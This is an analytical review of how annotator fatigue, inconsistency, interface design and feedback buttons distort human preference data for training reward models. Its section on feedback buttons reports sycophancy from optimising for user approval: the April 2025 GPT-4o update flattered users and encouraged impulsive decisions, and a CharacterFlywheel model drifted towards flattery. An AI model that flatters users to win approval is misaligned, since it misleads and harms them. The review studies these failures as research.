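A fall in agreement between annotators can look like fatigue but have other causes. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. They also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but mostly early on, while agreement was still high.

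The researchers suspect that two of the students were labelling without much thought, because their runs of identical labels grew from an average of about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. This is weak evidence, because with the final mix of labels, tweets in random order would produce an average run of about 1.6 even if every label were right.

Agreement depended most on whether the students labelled a tweet at about the same time. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. The later batches overlapped with tests and deadlines and took longer, so outside pressure could explain part of the decline. Students working at the same time may also have discussed the tweets, which would have made the early agreement misleadingly high, although the researchers say the students worked independently.

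Later judgements can also be better. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 workers scored five items, with two workers for every possible order. Scores for good and bad items were close together at the start and further apart at the end, probably because workers had learned what range to expect. Practice and fatigue can therefore both affect judgements in the same session, so it is hard to say why annotators in the five-design hate speech experiment flagged fewer tweets on a second pass.

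In preference data, random mistakes by tired annotators would do less harm than a habit of relying on a cue such as length. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to audit preference data for changes in a rater's state during the work, but such changes are not yet an established source of bias.

### Deadlines and pay at work

Researchers sometimes combine pay per task with a time limit. For *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025), evaluators compared 250 pairs of responses and were paid per pair. The researchers say this payment encouraged careful consideration, but paying per pair rewards speed unless someone also checks the work. They added the time limit to imitate users who make quick judgements. That is reasonable if a developer wants to predict first impressions, but it fits less well with the instructions, which asked evaluators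 to weigh five qualities, including completeness and relevance.

Commercial developers publish little about their timers, quotas and pay, so raters' accounts can be valuable evidence of working conditions. A rater can report that the screen showed a countdown, that slow work led to fewer tasks, or that long and short conversations paid the same. Such a report is more convincing if other raters independently describe the same thing, or if a contract or screenshot supports it. A survey could show how common these conditions are if it reached a representative group of raters, rather than mainly those with a complaint.

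Raters' testimony is much weaker evidence about the labels. Raters may have chosen well despite feeling rushed, or missed errors without knowing it even when they felt comfortable. A sincere admission of guessing doesn't show how often other raters guessed, or whether the guesses favoured a particular kind of response. To find out, a developer could randomly assign raters different deadlines or pay schemes and compare their labels on the same items.

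## Inconsistency in existing preference data and its effect on reward models

Testing deadlines or pay schemes requires new annotators. A cheaper way to find unreliable judgements is to search existing datasets for cases where one person judged nearly the same thing twice. If the two judgements differ a lot, at least one of them poorly reflects what that person thinks.

### An audit of two datasets

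Ghafouri and colleagues did this with two public datasets. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 chatbots and rated each reply by dragging a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number, so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States rated 150 requests to an AI assistant from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

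Ghafouri and colleagues found similar requests by using a small language model to turn each text into a list of numbers. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the model represents two texts as the same and near 0 when it represents them as unrelated. They kept pairs that were rated by the same person and had a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

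By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. In the most striking case, one person gave the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") scores of 10, 50 and 100.

### What the percentages count

The PRISM figure includes both real contradictions and reasonable differences in rating. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. The other 71 had matching requests but different replies, so a careful person could well rate them differently.

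The 20% is also hard to reconcile with the other PRISM figures. In the same table, the average difference across all 683 pairs is 23.7 points. If 80% of pairs differed by less than 15 points, the others would have to differ by more than 60 on average, but the inconsistent ratings of identical replies differed by only 35. A robustness check in the appendix, with the same similarity threshold, covers 43,933 pairs, 55% of them classed as inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The larger count may include different replies to a single message, since PRISM participants saw up to four at a time and were asked to tell them apart.

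Some ratings of identical replies may come from a single turn rather than separate occasions. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM showed two replies from the same model, which can be word for word the same if the user's message is simple. Several published examples look like this. For instance, it is unlikely that anyone typed "You can clearly see he is confused and befuddled" in two different conversations.

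In four of the nine published examples, one score is exactly 50, which an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle. People shown two identical replies may have moved one slider and left the other alone. That would be an effect of the interface, but a different one from the unstable opinions the audit describes. The data are public, so anyone could check whether the paired ratings came from the same screen.

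The PluriHarms figure has a different problem. Its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of requests. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two of them. Similar requests in this dataset are therefore likely to be versions of the same starting request, written to differ in harm.

Ghafouri and colleagues decided in a follow-up analysis that four of the seven pairs did differ. One request asked how a school records grades, for example, and its partner asked what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. By the appendix's definitions, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings came from people who rated the more harmful request as more harmful. (A note in the main text defines the categories differently, but that definition does not fit the totals.)

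The three remaining pairs are better evidence. One researcher judged the two requests in each pair equivalent, but people rated them more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems received average ratings of 80 and 65. The wording may have changed how dangerous the same request seemed, or people may have seen a difference the researcher did not. Nobody rated the same request twice, so it isn't clear how far apart the ratings would have been if the wording had been identical.

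Ghafouri and colleagues chose a threshold of 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a person's ratings. If those differences follow a bell curve around zero, about a third will exceed one standard deviation in either direction, however careful the annotators are.

### Forty-four cases in four categories

In their audit, Ghafouri and colleagues also tried to explain the contradictions by hand-sorting the 44 cases in PRISM where the request, reply and model were all identical. They attributed 25 to the absence of any opinion, 14 to preferences constructed on the spot, four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view.

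The researchers point out that all 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk fell into the "no opinion" category, and take this as a sign that the categories are meaningful. But they had put those cases there partly because nobody could plausibly have an opinion about a greeting, so the pattern follows from how they sorted the cases. A misclick would also produce the same two numbers as having no opinion. They acknowledge that they cannot observe what people were thinking, and that looking only at inconsistent cases cannot show how common each cause is.

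The audit did not test different interfaces. The closest it came was a survey that included two versions of a question, "How much do you like this answer?" and "How much do you prefer this response?", but it surveyed only 15 people, too few to establish much.

### Did inconsistent annotators change the harm verdicts?

The audit's most quoted result is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency. The researchers grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator:

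inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within a theme / variance expected for a random set of that person's ratings

A ratio well below 1 means the person rated requests on the same theme similarly. But each theme can include both mild and severe requests, so someone who judges every request on its details may spread their ratings as widely within a theme as outside it, and get a ratio near 1. Someone who gives 95 to anything that mentions children gets a low ratio on that theme. The ratio may therefore partly reflect whether a person judges by topic or by detail.

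Annotators with low ratios also gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to be more lenient. The scale's upper limit could produce some of this pattern even if annotators were equally consistent. A strict annotator who rates most requests above 90 and a few harmless ones near zero will have little variation within most themes and a lot overall, which gives a low ratio.

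To see how this affected verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, with 50 as the dividing line. When they drew only from the more consistent half, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3%. When they drew only from the less consistent half, it changed for 11 requests. The published figure of 18.7% is the sum of the two, so it seems to combine the effects of opposite filters. The 13.2 points is also the gap between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

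Li and colleagues had deliberately filled the dataset with borderline requests, so small changes in strictness could easily change the outcome of a vote. There was also no comparison with a randomly chosen half of the annotators. For a developer who uses small panels, the result still suggests that a stricter panel could change about one verdict in nine on requests like these. It does not show that the stricter verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering annotators this way improves a reward model.

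### Asking the same people again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested consistency directly by having 10 people compare the same pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, although with so few comparisons that difference could be due to chance.

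Suppose each person has a stable preference and chooses against it with the same probability e each time. The probability that they make the same choice twice is (1 − e)² + e², so 68% agreement gives an e of 20%. Under this simple model, one in five recorded choices contradicts the person's preference. Because the interface was the same both times, this is a rough measure of ordinary inconsistency. Any effect of changing the interface would be added to it.

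Other judgements look steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then later rated the same pair in reverse order. Every second rating was within one point of the first on a five-point scale. But one point is a quarter of that scale's range, so a one-point change would count as inconsistent under Ghafouri and colleagues' 15-point rule.

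### Swapping people's choices

Annotators may not notice if the record of their choice is wrong. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Psychologists call this failure choice blindness.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated this with chatbot responses. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the response the person had rejected.

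People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the other response as specific and accurate, though it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

The 91% overstates how many people were fooled. AI raters, whose work Wu checked by hand, compared each written reason with the two responses:

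| What the reason described | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that the response shown was not the one chosen | 9% |
| Described the response the person had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped response | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, people defended their original choice while the page showed the other response. They may have written from memory without reading it. Nine people reported no swap during the task but described it in a questionnaire afterwards, so some probably noticed and said nothing. A paid worker who suspects a software fault has little incentive to report it if the page only requires a written explanation.

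Wu argues that preferences in RLHF depend on how the interface elicits them. The experiment doesn't test that, because failing to notice a swap doesn't show that the interface caused the original choice. Someone can choose a response for good reasons and forget which one it was a minute later, especially if both were mediocre. The software also recorded each choice before the swap, so the training label would have been right. A better test would have been to ask people to choose between the same responses again with a different interface.

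Some developers ask annotators to justify or edit the response they chose, as Meta did for Llama 3. Wu's results suggest that most annotators would not report a bug that displayed the wrong response at that stage. A written justification is also poor evidence that the recorded choice is correct.

Replacing people with AI judges brings a different weakness, which is that the judges can be talked out of their choices. Wu told 15 models that they had picked the response they had actually rejected. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. When Wu instead said that the rejected response was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model switched to it 91% of the time.

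### Training on reversed labels

To measure how much damage wrong labels do, Wu then reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's dataset before training. The dataset has 160,800 comparisons for training and 8,552 for testing. Wu trained two small reward models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma with 2 billion, and repeated each training run several times.

Wu measured pairwise accuracy and margin on the untouched test data. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the annotator's chosen response higher. The margin is the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. By fitting a curve to the results, Wu estimated that the margin halves when 16.3% of labels are reversed for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy barely changed when smaller shares of labels were reversed.

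Much of this follows from the Bradley-Terry model. If software reverses a share f of labels at random, a record that favours A comes either from a person who preferred A and whose label was left alone, or from one who preferred B and whose label was reversed:

P(record favours A) = (1 − f) × P(A preferred) + f × (1 − P(A preferred))

If response A scores 2 points higher than response B, people prefer A 88% of the time. If 10% of the labels are reversed, the data show A as the preferred response 80% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points.

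| Labels reversed | Lead that the records imply when the true lead is 2 | Measured fall in DeBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 0.9 percentage points |
| 20% | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 |

Response A's lead shrinks as more labels are reversed, but A stays ahead until half of them are. Accuracy depends only on which response is ahead, so it can stay high while the margin falls sharply. The formula does not fully explain the results, because it predicts that any margin should halve by the time 25% of labels are reversed, and Gemma's halved only at a higher percentage.

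A smaller margin does not necessarily make a reward model worse. If every gap shrinks by half, the ranking of responses is unchanged, and a developer can double the scores to restore the gaps. The fall in accuracy is a better sign of lost information, and at 10% that fall is under one point. Wu rightly stresses that an ordinary quality check would miss a change that small, but it also does little harm as measured by accuracy.

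Other studies found larger losses. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered accuracy on a separate benchmark from 84.3% to 80.4%, and replacing half lowered it to 75.7%. Because many random labels are correct by chance, randomizing a quarter of the labels reverses about one in eight. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that accuracy fell sharply when the chance of a label being reversed depended on the pair being judged.

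Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the original labels were already wrong, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their annotators. This estimate may be low, because if both groups erred independently and equally often on questions with a right answer, 63% agreement would mean each was wrong about a quarter of the time.

### Close pairs and clear pairs

Interface effects should be strongest when two responses are close, so it matters which labels are wrong. Wu tested this by reversing 30% of labels, chosen from the pairs with the smallest margins, from those with the largest margins, or at random. Reversing the smallest-margin pairs almost destroyed the reward signal, and DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. That figure was 23% for the largest-margin pairs, which left the signal mostly intact, and 20% for random pairs.

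If this result holds up, a modest interface effect could do more harm than one would expect from the number of labels it affects. But the result is surprising, because the Bradley-Terry loss produces the largest gradients on clear pairs with the wrong label. Perhaps the training data contains so many clear pairs that the reward model still learns the right preferences from the correctly labeled ones.

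*RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that a model disagreed with, 25% of the same dataset, and training on the altered labels produced a better language model than training on the originals. Wu's small-margin pairs may have included many where the model disagreed with the annotator. If so, reversing such labels did severe damage in Wu's study but helped in *RLTHF*, which is another reason for caution.

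### The best-of-N test

Wu also ran a best-of-N test, because accuracy on pairs does not show what happens when a reward model chooses from many answers. A small language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model then picked its highest-scoring answer from sets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. Wu scored the winners with the reward model trained on the original labels.

A good reward model should pick better answers when it has more to choose from. With the reward model trained on the original labels, the top answer's score rose by 0.335 points on the judge's scale. The gain shrank as Wu reversed more labels and disappeared when half were reversed. At that point, picking the model's top answer was no better than picking at random.

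A developer who watched only the reward models' own scores would have seen what looked like steady progress. In every case, including the one with 50% of labels reversed, the winner's score rose as the set grew. This would happen even with meaningless scores, because a larger set is more likely to include a very high one. The highest of 64 random numbers from a bell curve is typically about 2.3 standard deviations above the average.

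This is stronger evidence of harm than the shrinking margin, because selecting the top answer depends only on how the answers rank. But the judge learned from the original labels, so the comparison favours reward models trained on nearly the same labels and hides any fault in the originals. No person compared the winning answers. Best-of-N is also simpler than reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. Wu expects greater damage under reinforcement learning but did not test this.

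### Reversed labels and interface effects

Wu chose the reversal rates, and nobody has measured an interface that reverses 30% to 50% of preference labels in ordinary annotation. In the experiments described earlier, rewording a question moved choices by about 10 percentage points at most, and pre-selecting an answer moved them by about 8. Showing an answer instantly on the French comparison site reduced how often people chose it by much more, but only when the other answer appeared gradually. Software faults can cause reversals at the higher rates. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and correcting the affected ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples.

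Random reversals also omit the systematic bias that makes some interface effects dangerous. They do not favour either of two equally good responses, whereas a layout that shifted the same number of choices towards short responses would train the reward model to score short responses higher.

Wu's experiments may therefore exaggerate the problem because they use high error rates, and understate it because most of the errors are random. A test closer to real interface effects would bias a realistic share of labels towards one feature, such as length, and measure whether the trained model's answers changed.

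### Feedback buttons in products

Chatbot users also supply feedback by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Unlike a paid annotator, a user decides whether to respond and usually judges one answer without seeing an alternative. The feedback a developer receives therefore depends on when users choose to press the button.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training a chatbot already in public use, reports that users often skipped the thumbs-up button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and pressed it when they got a final answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries such as "thank you" are common, and this rewarded flattery. The balance of positive and negative feedback varied between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation,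 so the model could predict a thumbs-up from the type of task rather than the quality of the answer.

Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 5% of final answers and 1% of clarifying questions. A chatbot trained to maximise thumbs-up will guess what the user wants even when asking would lead to a better answer. The developers used predicted thumbs-up only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers, and did not train the chatbot directly on the predictions. Their account is based on experience with one product, and they did not compare different buttons or different times for showing them.

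A developer can predict clicks very well without solving this problem. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model on "Love" reactions. Across 10 past updates, its predicted rate of these reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate. The researchers still warn against using the model alone, because it mainly captures a positive tone.

The best-known failure involving such feedback came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

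OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

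This admission is credible because it goes against OpenAI's interest, but the company calls it an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI has not published a comparison with and without the thumbs data. The buttons plausibly contributed, but it is unclear how much.

Before OpenAI released the update, a small group of users tried it, and the company looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side choices and how much they used it. The results were good. But if users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a model that has learned to flatter will score well on a test that counts those ratings. OpenAI had no separate test for sycophancy at that stage. Although some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, the company released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

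## Remedies and how well they have been tested

A separate test for sycophancy might have warned OpenAI, but it would not have improved the clicks. Researchers have tried to improve them by changing the screen, changing the procedure around it, or replacing the annotator with an AI judge. Most have tested whether the labels change, but few have tested whether the trained model gets better.

### Splitting responses into claims

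*DxHF* describes a screen designed to make long responses easier to compare (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the Shi and colleagues who studied AI help for safety reviewers). GPT-4 splits each response into short claims, each containing one piece of information. Another model estimates how relevant each claim is to the user's request, and the screen shows less relevant claims in paler grey. Lines connect similar claims in the two responses. The full text stays available, and the claims appear only if the annotator clicks a button.

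The researchers recruited 160 people, who each judged five pairs with DxHF and five on an ordinary side-by-side screen. The pairs came from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, and a choice counted as accurate if it matched the dataset's label. Accuracy was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% without it, a difference of about one extra match in every 21 comparisons. Comparisons took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF.

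The gain was 6.4 points when the researchers excluded cases in which people said they were completely certain. But people reported their certainty after using each screen, so the screen may have affected which cases were excluded.

The dataset's labels are an unreliable guide to the right answers, given the low agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators. If 80% of the labels are right and their errors are unrelated to the participants' errors, the two scores correspond to true accuracies of about 77% and 69%, a larger gain than the one measured. But the study can't rule out that DxHF instead drew attention to whatever the 2022 annotators happened to value. It also used only ten pairs, chosen to exclude short responses, large differences in length and questions that needed specialist knowledge.

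A developer could instead put the extra time toward more annotators. If three people each match the key 61.6% of the time, independently, their majority matches it 67.1% of the time. That is close to what one person achieves with DxHF, so DxHF uses less annotator time if an ordinary comparison takes more than nine seconds. But DxHF's mistakes may be systematic, because the software fades the same claims for every annotator. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the language model could introduce its own bias.

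They also had 36 people test versions without the connecting lines or without the grey shading. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full screen, 65.7% without the lines and about 63% without the shading. Each version had only 108 comparisons, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers do not recommend DxHF for judging tone, style or coherence. They did not train a reward model on the labels.

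### Comparing groups of behaviours

Interactive groupwise comparison (IGC) is meant to collect more preferences in the same time. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, designed it for simulated robots, whose behaviour people can judge from short videos. Software arranges similar videos together in a circular chart. The user picks two groups, removes any videos that don't belong, and chooses the better group. The software turns that one judgement into as many training pairs as there are videos in the larger group.

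Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning taught a hopping robot to move forward, spending 21 minutes using IGC and 21 minutes comparing single pairs. They produced 86.7% more preferences with IGC, and 10.8% of those were wrong, compared with 12.8% for single pairs. The robots trained with IGC scored higher on average (1,043 against 648), but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found IGC harder to use, even after half an hour of training with the two tools.

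The 86.7% figure is based on the number of training pairs, and pairs that come from one judgement contain less information than the same number of pairs judged separately. Kompatscher and colleagues found signs of this in simulations. When they limited every method to the same number of pairs, groups picked by software produced worse robots than single pairs did. Groups picked by a simulated user with access to the robots' true scores did better than single pairs, but not significantly. OpenAI had a related problem with the pairs from InstructGPT's rankings.

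IGC's chart hides the reward model's predictions so that they don't influence the user, and other interfaces could easily copy this. The rest of the design is hard to apply to chatbots because people can't take in a group of long answers at a glance. The researchers recommend fewer than 200 behaviours per round and doubt that their design would scale to language models.

### Judging before seeing a suggestion

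To prevent anchoring, an interface can ask for the annotator's own answer before it shows the model's. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis.

| | Flags shown from the start | Flags shown after a first diagnosis |
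|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that the radiologist marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on less disputed findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Judging first made the radiologists more independent but no more accurate, partly because the AI alone was right 94% of the time. They revised only 70 of 10,560 first answers after seeing the flags. The extra step added no measurable time, but the radiologists' speeds varied so much that a study of 19 people could have missed a real delay.

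Other experts have let late advice influence them much more. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made a numerical estimate, saw an AI's estimate and then gave a final one. In a regression predicting the final estimate, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44, so raising the AI's estimate by 10 points would raise the final one by about 4.4. The AI's estimate influenced experts whether it was better or worse than their own. The contrast may arise because people can move a number part of the way towards the AI's, but can only keep or reverse a yes-or-no diagnosis.

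*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier studies that found a similar trade-off. People who answer before seeing advice are less likely to accept it when it is wrong, but experts who do so also make less use of advice that is better than their own judgement.

For training data, the main benefit of this method is that the first answer gives developers an unaided label for every item. If they also store the second answer, they can see what the suggestion changed. However, annotators must do the whole task themselves, so suggestions no longer save labour. A compromise that requires less work is to hide the suggestions on a random tenth of the items and use those as a baseline.

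Hiding suggestions does not remove other defaults. The radiologists' screen also asked how likely each finding was, with the answer preset to 0%. About three-quarters of the recorded estimates were 0%, and the researchers could not tell which of these were deliberate answers and which were skipped questions.

### Confidence, alternatives and prompts to reflect

Showing people a model's confidence did not prevent over-reliance in the fact-checking experiments, although it is meant to help them decide when to trust the model. Jain and colleagues had more success using the confidence score to combine AI and human ratings, which worked better than using either alone. Developers can accept the AI's verdict when its confidence is high and have a person judge the rest. This saves labour, but nobody catches the AI's confident mistakes unless people also check a random sample of the high-confidence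 verdicts.

Listing alternative answers did no better in the safety-review study. A related proposal, evaluative AI, would show evidence for and against each option without recommending one. Jain and colleagues' evidence-only display is similar, but its benefit faded once the reviewers had practice.

Some interfaces use prompts that make people stop and think before they can continue. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several such prompts on 214 people who reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task. A prompt about the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Such a prompt could suit agents that present a plan for approval, but it may work less well for someone who approves 50 requests in a session, because people can learn to click through it.

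### Random order, flipped duplicates and repeated items

Random ordering takes almost no effort, but it does not show how strongly position affects annotators' choices. A developer can measure this by presenting some pairs twice with the sides swapped.

An annotator with a stable preference and no position habit picks the same response both times. If the choice changes, the annotator must have picked the first position twice or the second position twice. Under the Bradley-Terry formula with the position term b introduced earlier:

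(pairs where the first position won twice) / (pairs where the second position won twice) = exp(2b)

The difference in quality between the responses cancels out, so close and clear pairs can be counted together. Suppose annotators judge 1,000 pairs in both orders, and the response shown first wins both times in 170 pairs, while the response shown second wins both times in 90. Then b is half the natural logarithm of 170/90, or about 0.32, which would turn an even split into 58–42 in favor of the first position.

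Annotators changed their choice in 260 of these pairs, but position did not cause all of the changes. Even if annotators had no habit of favoring one position, they would sometimes be inconsistent, and those changes would split about evenly between the two positions. Repeating some pairs without swapping the sides measures that inconsistency directly. The formula also assumes that people don't remember their first answer, so the repeats should come well after the originals.

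Each duplicate costs as much as a new comparison. Watts and colleagues repeated 10% of their comparisons with the responses swapped, which most projects can afford. These checks only catch bias that changes between showings, so an annotator who always picks the longer response would look consistent.

### Estimating an interface effect from two versions

A developer can detect a bias that stays the same on every showing by changing the interface. For example, the developer could randomly assign 100 annotators to two screens, one showing both responses in full and the other showing the first 100 words of each, with a button for the rest. Each annotator would judge 40 pairs in which one response is clearly longer.

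| | Full text | First 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 50 | 50 |
| Comparisons | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Longer response chosen | 60% | 52% |

The estimated effect of the short screen is −8 percentage points. If all 4,000 choices were independent, the standard error would be about 1.6 points. But some people like long answers more than others, so 40 choices by one person are less informative than single choices by 40 people. If differences between annotators explain 3% of the variation, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + 39 × 0.03, or 2.17, and the standard error becomes 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −12.5 to −3.5 points.

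In log-odds, 60% is 0.41 and 52% is 0.08. The short screen therefore costs the longer response about 0.33 points. The developer can include this cost when fitting the reward model:

P(longer response preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_long − r_short − c·v)))

Here v is 1 for the short screen and 0 for the full one, and c is about 0.33. After training, the developer drops c and keeps the scores. Labels from the short screen remain useful, and on average they no longer penalise length more than labels from the full screen do.

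This correction makes the two screens consistent, but it can't show which one produced more accurate judgments. The people who saw the full text may have been impressed by length. If careful experts would choose the longer response only half the time, the short screen was closer to their judgment, and the correction would make the reward model worse. Finding out requires an outside standard, such as ratings from experts who have plenty of time to check each response.

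The comparison also can't detect a bias that both screens share. If neither has a tie button, for example, the experiment can't measure the effect of leaving it out. It doesn't identify the affected labels either. A net shift of 8 points could mean that 8% of choices changed in one direction, or that 20% changed in one direction and 12% in the other.

A correction formula cannot account for text that annotators never read. If a long response contains a serious mistake in its last paragraph, annotators with the short screen may have missed it. The correction would then raise that response's score because it is long, when a full reading would have lowered it.

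Real data have the same limits. Reiter and colleagues calculate that, in the five-design experiment, asking about hate speech and offensive language together lowered the share of tweets that people labeled offensive by 6 percentage points. An analyst could add 6 points to the estimated share but would not know which tweets to relabel. The researchers also warn that two designs can reveal a problem without showing its full range, and they recommend testing more designs when the absolute percentage matters. Using one design throughout is safer for comparing groups, if it affects every group the same way.

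### Records of the interface

The position formula and the correction for screen version both need a dataset that records what each annotator saw. Reiter and colleagues want reports on AI labelling to give the model and version, the prompt, the task's structure and format, whether the model was asked for its confidence, the temperature (a setting for randomness) and the date. For human labels, the equivalent would include screenshots, instructions, answer options, defaults, time limits and pay. The record for each label should also include the screen version and the position of each response, because a general description can't show which labels came from which screen.

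Shi (2026) argues in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* that alignment researchers often treat the interface as an implementation detail. Shi compares six interfaces, including DxHF, IGC and InstructGPT's ranking screen, by how each selects, displays and records responses. Describing interfaces this way would make published descriptions easier to compare, but Shi does not test whether it improves the data collected.

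Second-hand descriptions are a poor substitute for original records. For example, Shi, a co-author of the IGC paper, writes that IGC groups behaviours with a method called t-SNE, but the paper reports that the team tried t-SNE and chose a different method because it formed better groups.

Keeping these records takes little effort, though companies may not want to publish screens they regard as a competitive advantage. The records don't improve the labels, but others can use them to look for interface effects that the original team never considered.

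### Warnings, disclosure and bonuses

Telling people to be careful is one of the easiest remedies, but the results so far are discouraging. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, asked six analysts to assign topics to school improvement plans. The analysts worked without AI, with a language model's suggestions, or with suggestions and an explicit warning about anchoring.

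| | No suggestions | Suggestions | Suggestions and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Agreement between analysts (kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

The warning removed only 2 of the 19 points that the suggestions had added. The analysts also worked fastest when warned, though checking more carefully would normally take longer. But they reached the warned condition last, so practice could explain their speed.

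In an earlier stage, pairs of analysts drew up their own lists of topics. The warned pair's list overlapped most with the AI's, at 7 of 11 topics, compared with 3 of 8 for the pair who saw suggestions without a warning. Each list came from only two people, so this is very weak evidence. Six analysts are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from warnings, and Akter and colleagues had no independent answer key to show when agreeing with the AI was a mistake. Still, the result fits the autocomplete experiments, where warnings didn't help either.

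Disclosing that suggestions came from an AI made little difference in the community-conversation study. A small bonus for accuracy had no clear effect in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment. Choosing sceptical reviewers might catch more errors but also lead to more mistaken rejections.

### Steering annotators on purpose

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed how annotators were trained and what they were asked, so that their choices would fit the standard the algorithm assumed. This is arguably a remedy because every algorithm that learns from choices assumes something about what a choice means. If annotators use a different standard, the reward model learns something that neither they nor the developer intended. The question "Which answer is better?" leaves each annotator to pick a standard, and asking a more precise question is good practice in survey research.

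The main objection is that steered labels can't show whether the developer picked the right standard. If a company teaches annotators to value brevity, their choices will fit a reward model that scores short answers higher, whether or not users want them. People can also follow a rule they don't endorse, as some did in the driving game.

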